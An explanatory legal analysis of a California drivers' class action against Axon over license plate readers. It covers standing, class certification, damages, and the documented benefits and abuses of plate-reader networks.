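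Two more recent decisions went in opposite directions. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over data Meta allegedly obtained from the state motor vehicle department's website. The plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received any personal or embarrassing information. They had argued that the collection was invasive even if the data wasn't sensitive (Law360, *Meta's Data Collection From DMV Is Invasive, Calif. Drivers Say*). But in May a federal judge in San Francisco found it plausible that a company had injured television viewers by profiling them and by collecting and commercially using their viewing histories, according to Law360's *Smart TV Viewer Data Class Action Narrowed, But Privacy Claims Proceed* (2026).

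The television case suggests how the drivers could strengthen their complaint. If they can describe how Fusus and Axon Evidence reveal the habits of an identifiable driver, their case will be closer to the viewers' than to the pet store customer's. It would also help to show that Axon's cameras recorded each named plaintiff repeatedly. Camera maps like the one on DeFlock The USA's website could help drivers show that their commutes pass several readers, but a map alone can't prove that a camera saved their plates.

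### Is missing information a federal injury?

The drivers could also rely on their right to know in federal court. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted a lack of information as a concrete injury. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), it allowed voters to sue because they had not received information about an organization's donors and spending. The voters said that election law required the organization to disclose this information and that it would help them evaluate candidates.

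The Court was stricter in *TransUnion*, where some of the plaintiffs complained that the company had mailed them required information in the wrong format. The justices noted that these plaintiffs had received the information, and quoted a lower court's view that an "informational injury that causes no adverse effects cannot satisfy Article III." The Axon drivers can say that they received no policy at all, but they would still need to explain how not having one affected them.

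A driver would have a fairly good claim if they had searched Axon's website for a privacy policy to use in a city council debate over the cameras and found none. The claim would be much weaker if the driver first heard about the missing policy from a lawyer. Mata's failure to visit DRN's website counted against him in state court, and the same fact could be even more damaging in federal court.

A court outside California has rejected a claim similar to the drivers'. In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), a worker sued a company whose cafeteria vending machines took payment by fingerprint. Illinois law required the company to publish a policy on how long it would keep such data. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the company owed this duty to the public in general, so the worker had no standing to sue over its failure to publish the policy, though she could sue over its failure to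 obtain her informed consent. The ALPR Privacy Act has no consent requirement, so the drivers can't make that second claim under it. The judge in San Francisco doesn't have to follow *Bryant*, and the drivers can cite *Patel* to argue for a different result.

Article III is therefore probably a greater threat to the drivers' case than *Mata*. They have an appellate ruling in their favor on harm under the Act, but none on whether a missing plate-reader policy is a concrete injury in federal court.

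### What happens if standing fails?

A federal judge must check standing even if neither side raises it. When a defendant has moved a case from state to federal court and the judge finds no jurisdiction, federal law generally requires the judge to send it back. Mata asked the judge to do this if she doubted his injury. She refused at that point because he might have been able to fix the complaint. The case later returned to San Diego Superior Court, where it continued under its original number.

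The Axon drivers filed in federal court themselves, so there is no state court to send the case back to. If they lack standing and cannot fix their complaint, the judge will have to dismiss it. Such a dismissal is normally "without prejudice," which leaves plaintiffs free to sue again in a court that can hear the claim. But in *Khamooshi v. Politico LLC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a suit with prejudice for lack of standing. Even then, a ruling that a court has no jurisdiction does not decide whether the defendant broke the law.

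If the case is dismissed, the drivers could refile in a California court, which would apply *Bartholomew* and isn't bound by Article III. Gibbs Mura filed its latest case against Flock in state court in November, three weeks after filing the Axon suit in federal court. The main risk is delay, because if drivers have three years to bring a claim, a new suit filed in late 2027 would normally cover only claims from late 2024 onward. But California judges can pause such a deadline for people who first sued in good faith in the wrong court. The state supreme court did so in *Addison v. State of California* (1978), after a federal court had dismissed a case for lack of jurisdiction.

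Axon could try to move the new case to federal court, but it would then have to show that the drivers did have a concrete injury, soon after benefiting from a ruling that they did not. DRN faced a similar problem in 2021, after it moved Mata's case to federal court. It argued there that he had suffered no harm, but said in its final brief that it was not challenging his standing under Article III. Winning such a challenge could have sent the case back to state court. Axon has the same reason to concentrate on the Act, because a ruling that the drivers were not "harmed" under section .54 could end their main claim, while a ruling that they lack federal standing might only move it to state court.

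## Can millions of drivers sue together, and for how much?

If the drivers' claims survive, a judge will still have to decide whether the few people who sued can represent everyone else. At the statutory minimum of $2,500 per driver, five drivers suing only for themselves could recover $12,500, while a class of one million could recover $2.5 billion.

Technology companies often stop class actions by relying on terms of service in which customers give up the right to join one. Axon lacks this defense because a driver who passes a police camera has no contract with the company.

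### The tests for a class

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets four requirements for any class. Plaintiffs must prove they meet all four, so judges usually decide whether to allow the class after the two sides have exchanged evidence, often more than a year into a case.

The class must be too large for every member to join the suit individually, a requirement called numerosity. Courts often accept as few as 40 members, so drivers recorded by a thousand cameras would easily qualify.

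Commonality means that class members share at least one question whose answer would resolve a central issue for all of them. Here, those questions could include whether Axon operates the system and whether it published the required policy. Both concern Axon's conduct, not any driver's. If Axon operated the system in some years but not others, a judge could divide the class into periods.

Typicality requires the named drivers' claims to resemble everyone else's. A woman named Lineberry failed this test in a suit over online tracking by AddShoppers, according to Fisher Phillips' *Federal Judge Denies CIPA Lawsuits Class Certification*. Her data was linked to other users, she could not remember visiting the website, and she had deleted important browsing history. A driver who shares a car could have similar trouble, so it would help the lawyers to choose people who can show they were driving,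 perhaps with phone location records.

Adequacy requires capable lawyers and named plaintiffs whose interests don't seriously conflict with those of the class. The lawyers should easily qualify. Conflicts among drivers are more likely to appear in a settlement, because some will want a payment and others will mainly want limits on the cameras.

To seek damages for a class, the drivers must also show that common questions predominate over individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives. A $2,500 claim is small enough for California's small claims courts, but few people would file one there if they had to argue about who operates a cloud database.

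A class that seeks only an injunction doesn't have to meet those two extra requirements. In April 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a court can grant an injunction to a whole class if one member has standing, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Source* (2026). The San Francisco judge doesn't have to follow that ruling, but the drivers could fall back on it.

The fallback could leave most drivers without money. The same newsletter describes a Ninth Circuit case in which the parties agreed in principle to settle for an injunction after a judge refused to approve a damages class. Other class members tried to intervene to appeal the refusal, but the court did not let them.

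### Finding the drivers

A license plate identifies a car, not the person driving it. Couples share cars, friends borrow them, and companies own fleets. The Act lets an "individual" sue, so a company that owns a recorded van probably can't claim the $2,500, but the van's driver might be able to.

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland reversed her approval of a class of tens of millions of Apple customers, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. The customers had accused Apple of raising prices by monopolizing the market for iPhone apps. The judge reversed her decision partly because she found that the plaintiffs had no reliable way to match Apple accounts to consumers while limiting the number of unharmed people in the class.

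The drivers could avoid part of this problem by defining the class as the registered owners of recorded cars. The state motor vehicle department has ownership records, and federal privacy law allows it to release names for use in a court case. But this definition would include parents whose child drives the car at college and exclude the child. An owner who was at home when a camera recorded the car would also have a weaker claim to a loss of privacy.

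Deleted records may be a bigger obstacle. If a city keeps readings for only 30 days, nobody may be able to list the cars its cameras recorded in 2024. Drivers can't replace the records from memory, since hardly anyone remembers passing a plate reader.

The lawsuit requires Axon to preserve relevant evidence that it controls, but Axon will presumably say that the police control the plate readings. It would also be awkward for the drivers to ask that surveillance records be kept longer. They could instead ask for a list of only plates and dates, without photographs or locations. Even so, the class might consist mostly of people recorded by agencies with long retention periods.

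These difficulties don't automatically defeat a class. In *Briseno v. ConAgra Foods* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that plaintiffs don't have to show an easy way to identify every member before a class is certified. California's state courts take a similar view, which would matter if the drivers had to refile there. In *Noel*, the state supreme court reversed a trial court's refusal to certify a class of people who had bought a $59.99 inflatable pool, according to Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Revises Ascertainability Prerequisite to Class Certification*. The trial court had refused because the plaintiff had not shown how to identify the buyers.

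If the judge approves a damages class, members must get the best practicable notice, including individual notice to those the parties can identify with reasonable effort. Members can then opt out and keep the right to sue separately. The lawyers could contact owners directly at their registration addresses and advertise a website to reach everyone else.

### Would proof of harm split the class?

If the harm is that Axon collected a driver's data without a public policy, as *Bartholomew* suggests, nearly every class member was harmed in the same way. If drivers must show something more, as in *Mata*, the court might have to find out who searched for each car and what happened afterward. These individual questions could easily outweigh the common ones.

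Federal standing makes the problem worse. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion* that every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages. The drivers' best evidence of such an injury would be months of detailed tracking, or a fruitless search for Axon's policy before a council meeting, but those facts vary from person to person. The drivers all share the complaint that the policy was missing, but most of them never looked for it, and that complaint is their weakest argument under Article III. This conflict is probably the most serious threat to a damages class in federal court.

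The drivers could reduce it by limiting the class to people the cameras recorded many times. The class would be smaller, but its members' injuries would be more similar and more convincing.

The Ninth Circuit is fairly tolerant of classes that may include some uninjured people. In *Olean v. Bumble Bee Foods* (2022), it rejected a rule that would have barred any class with more than a minimal number of uninjured members. In April 2026, a divided panel upheld a class suing Bayer after business groups urged it to bar classes with many possibly uninjured members, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Drake v. Bayer Healthcare LLC*. The Supreme Court agreed to consider the issue in another case in 2025 but dismissed that case without deciding the issue.

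The Act's fixed minimum also helps, because the court wouldn't have to calculate each driver's loss. Individual losses were an obstacle in a San Jose data-breach case, where a federal judge certified several groups for nominal damages but not other damages. In July, the judge declined to modify that order, according to Mealey's *Motion To Modify Class Certification Denied In Data Breach Class Action* (2026).

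A court can also undo its approval of a class. Proskauer's *Employer May Pursue Contractual Interference Claims Against Competitor for Raiding Employees* describes a California case under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act in which a trial court certified a class, then decertified it because another decision had required a concrete injury. An appeals court reversed the decertification because it found no such requirement in the statute. A new ruling on what "harmed" means in the ALPR Privacy Act could similarly change the size of the drivers' class, or end it.

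### What happened to the class in *Mata*

A California court has already allowed drivers to sue together under the Act. In September 2023, the San Diego judge in Guillermo Mata's case certified a class of California residents whose plate data DRN had collected at least 15 times since June 2017. Mata's lawyers estimated that the class included about 23 million people and sought $57.5 billion, according to Trellis' *California Class Action Alert*.

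The 15-scan minimum excluded people whose plates the cameras had scanned only once or twice. The Axon class, as reported, has no such minimum. DRN still had billions of old images, so the lawyers could check whether a particular car qualified. SFGATE reported that a website let Californians look up their own plates. Members received notice in early 2024 and had until March 7 to opt out by letter (Styf, 2024).

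The decision only partly helps the Axon drivers, because the judge applied California's class action rules, which are similar but not identical to Rule 23, and did not have to consider Article III standing. A federal judge in San Francisco could accept that plate-reader cases raise common questions and still find that too many of the drivers cannot prove an injury.

The class never reached the jury trial set for May 17, 2024. Cagle and colleagues write that the judge tentatively ruled for DRN that month and made the ruling final in July. The appeals court affirmed it this year. Certification greatly increased the amount DRN could lose but did not strengthen Mata's own claim.

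The class members got no money from the judgment. It is less clear whether the court formally dissolved the class. California Courts Newsroom's *San Diego appeals court finds that license plate data collection alone* (2026) describes the appeal as an attempt to revive the class action, while O'Neal writes in *When "Creepy" Is Not Enough* that Mata "has sought to lead" one. Neither source mentions a decertification order.

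The distinction could matter to drivers who want to sue DRN again. A judgment after certification and notice normally binds class members who didn't opt out. However, the courts ruled against Mata because he himself had not been harmed, so a driver whose records someone had misused could argue that the judgment shouldn't apply to them. The judgment does not prevent anyone from suing Axon.

### How far back can the class go?

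The ALPR Privacy Act doesn't set a deadline for suing, so courts have to use one of California's general time limits. The usual limit for claims based on a duty created by statute is three years, which would start the class period on November 3, 2023.

If the complaint covers all of 2023, the readings from January through October are probably too old to sue over. The drivers could argue that the time limit should not start running until a person had reason to discover the violation. This argument is sensible because few people notice the cameras, but it could raise individual questions about what each driver knew.

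Axon might argue that drivers have only one year to sue, California's usual limit when an individual seeks a statutory penalty. In *Pompey v. Bank of Stockton*, an appeals court applied that limit to a remedy under a state car-financing law, according to Justia's *California Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. The court treated the remedy as a penalty because the remedy applied regardless of fault or actual damages and left judges little discretion.

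The drivers have the better argument for a three-year deadline to sue, though there is a real risk that a court will apply the one-year limit for penalties. The $2,500 minimum resembles a penalty because it can far exceed a driver's loss, but the Act calls it "liquidated damages," requires both harm and knowledge, and provides separately for punitive damages. The class period in *Mata* began almost four years before Mata sued, but that doesn't show that the judge ruled on the deadline.

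A shorter period would exclude fewer people than one might expect, because Axon's fixed cameras are recent and a commuter recorded in 2024 has probably passed a camera again in the past year. If each driver can recover only once, that commuter's claim would be worth the same under either period.

### What the claims could add up to

At the statutory minimum, the totals grow quickly.

| Drivers in the class | Total at $2,500 each |
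|---|---|
| 2,000 | $5 million |
| 100,000 | $250 million |
| 1 million | $2.5 billion |
| 23 million, the estimate in *Mata* | $57.5 billion |

The total for one million drivers is more than Axon's 2024 revenue of about $2.1 billion. None of the totals includes punitive damages or attorney's fees.

The Class Action Fairness Act requires more than $5 million in dispute for federal jurisdiction. The court adds the members' claims together, so 2,001 drivers each claiming the $2,500 minimum would meet the threshold. Axon cannot defeat jurisdiction merely by predicting that it will win or pay much less.

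The statute also has exceptions that keep mainly local disputes in state court, including the home-state and local-controversy exceptions in Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter 4th Quarter 2024*. Most of the drivers may be Californians, but these two exceptions probably don't apply because they also require a significant defendant from the state where the plaintiffs sued, and Axon is based in Arizona.

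### Is it $2,500 per person, per scan or per violation?

The Act allows an individual to recover actual damages or $2,500 in liquidated damages, whichever is greater. It doesn't specify whether a driver can receive the $2,500 more than once. The law firm Manatt described the amount as $2,500 per violation in one alert and as a per-person minimum in a later one.

Suppose Axon's cameras record a commuter twice a day for 250 working days. If the Act allows one minimum award per person, the commuter gets $2,500. If it allows one per scan, the commuter gets $1.25 million. If it allows one per type of violation, the commuter might get $5,000 by proving that Axon had no policy and failed to secure the data.

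The per-person reading fits the text best. The Act lets an individual harmed by a violation sue and sets a minimum for that individual's damages. By contrast, California's wiretapping law expressly sets damages of $5,000 "per violation." Plaintiffs' lawyers have often used the per-person figure themselves, as in the $57.5 billion demand in *Mata*. Levine's *Home Depot License Plate Surveillance Class Action (2026)* reports that the suit against Home Depot also seeks at least $2,500 per person.

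Awarding damages for each scan would also produce absurd totals. Cagle and colleagues note that DRN made 1.8 billion scans in California between 2017 and 2023. At $2,500 per scan, DRN would owe $4.5 trillion, roughly the size of California's economy. The total would depend on software settings too, such as how Axon's cameras merge repeated readings of the same car.

But the prospect of absurdly large damages doesn't always persuade courts to limit claims. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a separate claim arose each time the restaurant chain White Castle scanned a worker's fingerprint without proper consent, even though the company had warned that damages could exceed $17 billion. The court suggested that trial judges could award less, and the next year the legislature limited each person to one recovery.

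### What keeps the total down

A judge probably couldn't refuse to approve the class just because the damages would be enormous. In *Bateman v. American Multi-Cinema* (2010), which concerned credit card details on printed receipts, the Ninth Circuit held that a trial judge was wrong to refuse approval on that ground. Any reduction in damages would more likely come after the class is approved.

Under the Act, the court "may" award one or more of the listed remedies, so a judge could order Axon to publish a policy and pay the drivers' lawyers without awarding damages. But if the court does award damages, the words "not less than" make it hard to justify $50 per driver. The drivers would argue that the judge can choose among the remedies but can't go below the minimum amount.

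The US Constitution also limits total damages. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, made 1,850,440 illegal prerecorded calls. Federal law set minimum damages of $500 per call, for a total of about $925 million. The Ninth Circuit accepted that $500 per call was constitutional but held that the combined award could still violate due process if it was "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable."

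The appeals court sent the question of whether $925 million was too much back to the trial judge and said that only extreme awards would fail the test. Awards of $2,500 each to about 370,000 drivers in the Axon case would reach the same total.

*Wakefield* provides no formula for reducing an award, so a judge would weigh factors such as the total, the defendant's culpability, and whether the violation was serious or technical. Axon would describe its offense as a missing web page that cost nobody any money. The drivers would respond that the legislature made published policies the main protection against secret collection, and that Axon had known about California's requirement since at least 2019. Axon would have a strong case for a reduction if the award reached billions of dollars and the drivers had no evidence of misuse.

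Most large class actions that aren't dismissed early end in a settlement, which doesn't have to meet the $2,500 minimum. Gibbs Mura, the firm behind the Axon suit, won $27.5 million from Thomson Reuters in 2025 over CLEAR, a database of personal information the company sells to investigators. That case did not rely on the ALPR Privacy Act, so it isn't a direct measure of what the Axon claims are worth.

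The firm says the case involved millions of Californians but gives no exact number, so payouts can only be roughly estimated. The settlement would come to $13.75 per person before fees with two million class members, or $2.75 with ten million. People who file claims often receive more because many others don't file. If lawyers received a quarter of the fund and 500,000 people split the rest equally, each would get about $41.

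At the statutory minimum of $2,500 per person, $27.5 million would cover only 11,000 drivers. Split among a million drivers, it would come to $27.50 each before fees, or 1.1% of the minimum. The drivers would probably demand more than $27.5 million because they could win much more under the Act, and Axon would probably offer less because of the drivers' problems with standing and the operator question.

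A judge has to approve any class settlement as fair, which limits how cheaply Axon could settle. In July, the federal appeals court in Chicago threw out Clearview AI's privacy settlement, which would have given class members a stake in the facial recognition company's value. The court called the benefits for the nationwide class comparatively "meager" and said that a representative of that class should have agreed to the deal before the trial judge approved it, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

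## What good and what harm have plate-reader networks done?

Plate readers have helped police find stolen cars, suspects and missing people. Officers have also used them to track former partners and help immigration agents, and some have held innocent drivers at gunpoint after a camera misread a plate. Most of the evidence for these benefits and harms concerns Flock, which has more than 120,000 cameras in the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Axon's cameras do much the same job, but some of the worst abuses depended on nationwide searches, which Axon says it doesn't offer.

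### The case for the cameras

In Charlotte, North Carolina, officers looking for a suspect used to stake out an intersection and write down passing plates, WCNC reports. More than 100 cameras now cover the city's busiest roads, and each can read up to 3,000 plates an hour. Police say the cameras help them arrest fugitives, find missing people and recover stolen cars.

Denver's police department calls plate readers "a very effective investigative tool" and believes they also deter thieves, according to Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026). The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, says its cameras have helped solve 15 murders, 17 kidnappings, nearly 100 shootings and 172 missing-person cases since 2024, a column in Jewish World Review reports. But "helped solve" could mean anything from a decisive lead to a minor one, and the figures don't show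 how many cases police would have solved without the cameras.

Flock's cameras reportedly helped police track the suspect in the 2025 Brown University shooting, which killed two students and injured nine other people, according to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. In a Flock survey of nearly 700 police agencies, more than 40% of the company's customers said its technology was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area.

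Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *In Defense of Flock* that police cameras can make criminal justice fairer and less punitive. Lehman quotes a rapper with a felony conviction who complains that driving past a camera with stolen plates now alerts police across San Francisco. If thieves expect to get caught, a city may deter them without long prison sentences.

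### Flock's own research

Flock Safety claims that its cameras are "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the U.S.," or about 700,000 crimes a year. The claim comes from a study that Flock employees did using FBI data and a 2023 survey of the company's customers. Two academics oversaw the study, and one of them has since questioned how it was done, according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

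The number is also hard to believe. American police solve about a fifth of the serious crimes reported to the FBI, so for the number to be right, Flock would need to have played an important part in about half of all solved cases.

Flock Safety (2025) also says that Oakland police raised their clearance rate for violent crime by 11% after installing its cameras. A clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually by making an arrest. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of anything else that changed in Oakland at the same time.

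### Independent studies of fixed cameras

The best evidence comes from a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers. Flock gave them its installation records but did not pay for the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). They write in City Journal that they compared 216 police agencies that had switched on their first cameras with about 1,800 agencies serving populations of similar size.

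Mourtgos and Adams compared the change in car thefts in cities with new cameras to the change in other cities. If thefts fell from 100 a month to 80 in the first group and from 100 to 90 in the second, the estimated effect of the cameras would be the gap between 80 and 90, a reduction of about 11%. They found a reduction of that size in the first year. According to Flock, the effect was concentrated in places where car theft had been worst.

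Arrests for car theft rose by about 16%. Police nationwide solved only 8.2% of reported car thefts by arrest in 2023, so a 16% increase from that rate would mean solving about 95 of every 1,000 thefts instead of 82. The cameras did not noticeably increase the share of stolen cars that owners got back, but recovered cars typically turned up about six hours sooner.

Arrests began rising a few months before the cameras went live, probably because departments often buy them as part of a broader push against car theft. That push might also explain some of the fall in thefts. Mourtgos and Adams note that other property crime did not fall as much, which makes a general drop in crime an unlikely explanation, but a police campaign aimed at car thieves would produce the same pattern. However, some of the comparison agencies may have had another company's cameras, which would make the study understate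 the benefit.

Mourtgos and Adams's study may be the first evaluation of fixed plate-reader networks across many cities. They believe it is the first evaluation of any fixed network, but researchers had already studied those in Charlotte and Atlantic City. In *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, Koper and Lum (2019) found that Charlotte police solved more car thefts and robberies after installing nearly 100 readers, especially near the cameras, but the improvement was not statistically significant after accounting for other factors. CEBCP's *LPR Deployment in the Field*, guidance from George Mason University, describes the evidence for modest gains in solving these crimes as tentative.

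Atlantic City is on an island, and its police put readers at every entrance and exit. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) found fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes afterward, but no reduction in violent crime overall. The study compared the city with its own past, so wider crime trends could explain some of the improvement.

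Critics have used weak comparisons too. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* notes that Atlanta police solved 9.9% of car thefts in 2021 and 3.9% in 2024. But a security flaw in Kia cars had caused a surge in thefts, and the share solved recovered to 10.2% in 2025. The drop in Denver's car thefts after the city shut off its Flock cameras is also weak evidence of the cameras' effect, because thefts were already falling.

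### Readers on police cars

Until 2025, Axon's own readings in California must have come almost entirely from patrol cars, and the evidence for car-mounted readers is weaker. City Journal describes two randomized experiments, both more than ten years old. In one, Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent patrols with plate readers to places where car theft was common, and found no effect on theft. In the other, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), police with readers recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests, but thefts did not fall.

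A follow-up to the Arizona experiment found that calls to police about drugs fell for several weeks in the areas where officers had used the readers, according to *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*.

*Do license plate readers enhance the initial and residual deterrent effects* (Koper, 2021) reports a later test of 785 patrols at 33 crime hot spots in a large suburban area. Officers with readers found more stolen cars than officers without them but did not make more arrests. They also did not reduce calls about crime or disorder, either during the patrol or after they left.

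Plate readers therefore seem to help police find stolen cars, and fixed networks probably reduce car theft modestly. There is much less evidence that they reduce violent crime. Axon's fixed cameras are too new for anyone to have published a comparable study of them, but there is no obvious reason why a good Axon camera would help police catch fewer thieves than a Flock camera.

### Searches for immigration agents and other states

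Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has obtained data from Flock's network by having local police run searches, according to 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. Records from Danville, Illinois, show more than 4,000 immigration-related searches by local and state police around the country between June 2024 and May 2025. Illinois law prohibits using plate data for immigration enforcement, as Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide* notes.

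A city may not know how widely police elsewhere search its cameras. 404 Media reports that Ball State University in Indiana released records showing that, in one month, at least ten agencies ran immigration-related searches that reached its campus cameras. The agencies included the Nebraska State Patrol and Florida's wildlife police.

California police have also shared plate data with federal agents. The Markup (2025) found that agencies in Southern California had broken state law this way more than 100 times in one month. The Los Angeles police and the sheriffs of San Diego and Orange counties ran searches for ICE and Customs and Border Protection. It is unclear whose cameras supplied the data. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate 'Immigration Protest' With AI-Camera System* found that another California department searched plate readers while investigating an "immigration protest,"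 and that police in the state were illegally sharing Flock data with other states.

Gibbs Mura's first *Class Action Complaint* against Flock alleges that agencies outside California searched the San Francisco police department's plate data more than 1.6 million times between August 2024 and February 2025, or roughly 7,500 times a day.

Probably few of those officers were looking for someone in San Francisco. A nationwide search most likely counts once for every database it reaches, which would explain why the complaint also alleges more than a million outside searches of data from Los Altos, a city of about 30,000 people. But an officer in another state could have learned that a car had been in San Francisco, and California's attorney general considers this kind of sharing illegal.

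In May 2025, an officer in Texas searched Flock's network for a woman who had given herself an abortion. The search covered more than 83,000 cameras, according to the ACLU and Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief in *Mata*. The local sheriff said that her family was worried about her safety, but NPR reports that deputies used the data to help investigate her, and Techdirt also describes the search as part of a hunt for someone who had had a medication abortion. The officer could search cameras in states where abortion was legal without asking the cities that had paid for them.

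Hotlists can also involve local police in immigration enforcement. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Flock's customers can choose to receive an alert when a camera detects a vehicle that ICE is looking for. Police in Sparks, Nevada, used this hotlist while their public website listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use. A published policy like the one the drivers want from Axon is useful only if somebody checks that the police and the company follow it.

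### Officers who looked up people they knew

The Washington Post found at least 50 police officers who had been charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, City Journal reports. Several had stalked their wives or former girlfriends. A Georgia police chief looked up an ex-girlfriend's plates about 600 times.

Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of misconduct. *Kenosha police ending Flock contract, moving to Axon* (Polcyn, 2026) reports at least 148 cases of alleged police misuse of Flock. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) lists more than 200 incidents, including wrongful stops. The Institute for Justice is a public-interest law firm that opposes much of this surveillance.

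Jarrett (2026) reports in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* that Georgia at one point accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents in the database. Georgia's officers don't necessarily behave worse than others, since some of the state's cases came to light because someone was checking. One department there fired five officers after a Flock tool flagged suspicious searches.

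Police misused databases long before plate readers were common. City Journal notes that in 2016 the Associated Press counted more than 325 cases over three years in which officers and other employees lost their jobs or were suspended for misusing confidential databases. An officer could use those older databases mostly to find out where a former partner lived, whereas plate reader data can show where that person went last night.

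Police often don't check their search logs, even though such searches should be easy to catch, since hundreds of searches for one plate look suspicious. California's state auditor reported in 2020 that none of the four agencies it examined, including Fresno's police department, had ever audited any user's searches. In one Missouri city, 85% of the searches had only a one-word reason and fewer than 3% were tied to a criminal case. Milwaukee assigned a detective to investigate a colleague's misuse of plate readers, and prosecutors later charged that detective with running 20 improper searches too.

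Mourtgos and Adams want regular audits by someone outside the police department, as the FBI already requires for access to its databases. That seems sensible, because neither a police chief nor a company that depends on police contracts has much reason to look for searches that would embarrass them.

### Gunpoint stops after misreadings

In February 2026 a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread the plate of an SUV. Officers held an innocent couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026).

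In Española, New Mexico, a camera allegedly read the last digit of a plate as a 7 instead of a 2. Police held the driver at gunpoint, according to EFF, and handcuffed her 12-year-old sister, CBS News reports. In California, Atherton police forced Jason Burkleo to lie on the ground at gunpoint after a plate reader confused an H with an M, and San Francisco police stopped Denise Green after one read a 3 as a 7.

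Human mistakes often make a camera's error worse. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* relays the story of a writer driving a Range Rover with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM. The stolen plate was 34 03 DTM, but someone had entered it in Flock's system as 34 DTM. The cameras missed the small digits in the middle of the writer's plate, so the two matched and police stopped the wrong driver.

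The known mistaken stops are very few compared with the number of plate readings. Flock's network makes more than 20 billion readings a month, according to the complaint against the company. But the tally includes only stops that became public, and even one can be terrifying or end in a shooting. Axon stresses human review, but this works only if the officer compares the photograph with the car, and EFF says none of the officers who stopped Green did.

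### Axon, Motorola and the new activity reports

The nationwide ICE searches, the search for the woman in Texas, the stop in Sherwood and the allegations about San Francisco's data all involve Flock. It is less clear whose cameras misread the plates in Española and Atherton. Green's stop was in 2009, before Flock existed and a decade before Axon announced its first plate reader.

The main accusation against Motorola is that it shared Californians' plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies. This accusation comes from the drivers suing the company and remains unproven.

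No comparable case involving Axon's plate readers seems to have become public. That is weak evidence that Axon's system is safer, because its fixed cameras are new and far fewer than Flock's, and journalists have had much more time to study Flock's records. Many of the Flock stories began with logs called network audits, which Cox says are essentially the same as Axon's activity reports.

By early December, 404 Media did not appear to have published any findings about misuse based on the six agencies' reports it had obtained. So far, the reports mainly show that some agencies will release their search logs, not whether officers have used the system properly.

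The sample is also small. Repeated searches for one plate could point to stalking, and the reasons officers gave for their searches could reveal work for ICE, unless those reasons were vague or false. Reports from a large California department would be much more relevant to the drivers' lawsuit, though they wouldn't show whether Axon had a privacy policy.

### Why cities are replacing Flock with Axon

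NPR reported in August, citing DeFlock's database, that about 100 cities had turned off Flock cameras, canceled contracts or rejected proposed deals. Some then bought plate readers from Axon. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that a significant number of agencies wanted to switch and credited the company's "controls and privacy work." Axon declined to tell NPR how much business it had gained. Flock says it will add seven times as many customers this year as it loses.

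Denver gave the clearest privacy reasons for leaving Flock. Its mayor announced in February that the city would replace Flock with Axon, which already supplied Denver's police body cameras and stored their video. Residents had worried that immigration agents could access the city's data through Flock. The new contract would bar sharing with federal authorities and limit how long the city keeps the data, according to Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026). Other Colorado police agencies would get access only if they accepted Denver's rules.

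FOX6 News' *Flock out, Axon in* reports that police in Kenosha, Wisconsin, are replacing 31 Flock cameras with 31 Axon Outposts. The city emphasized money and convenience. Axon already supplied its body cameras, Tasers and evidence storage, and a deputy police chief said the deal was "maximizing the savings to the city." *Cleveland looks to drop Flock, use Axon license plate readers* (Lewis and Castele, 2026) reports that Cleveland's mayor proposed a similar switch in November. Police there also already use Axon equipment.

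Fresno's council voted unanimously on December 3 for a five-year deal worth about $26.6 million, Morano reports. It includes 88 plate readers and an AI system for routine non-emergency calls. Residents had campaigned against Flock for almost a year and objected to Axon's cameras too. Council member Mike Karbassi promised to improve the rules but refused to "take away a tool" that police have long used to solve crimes. The council must approve an ordinance on how police may use the readers before the city turns them on.

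Reno's council was more divided, approving an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement 5 to 2, according to *Flock is out in Reno* (Heath, 2026). Denver planned to start with one year, and a contract as long as Reno's can make it harder to leave if Axon's system disappoints.

### Is this only a change of vendor?

Writing for the ACLU of Wisconsin, McCray Jones (2026) argues in *If You Love Flock Wait Till You Hear About Axon* that replacing Flock with Axon "is a vendor change" and that police would still have a searchable record of where people drive. McCray Jones wants governments to ban plate readers and, until then, to apply the same rules to every company.

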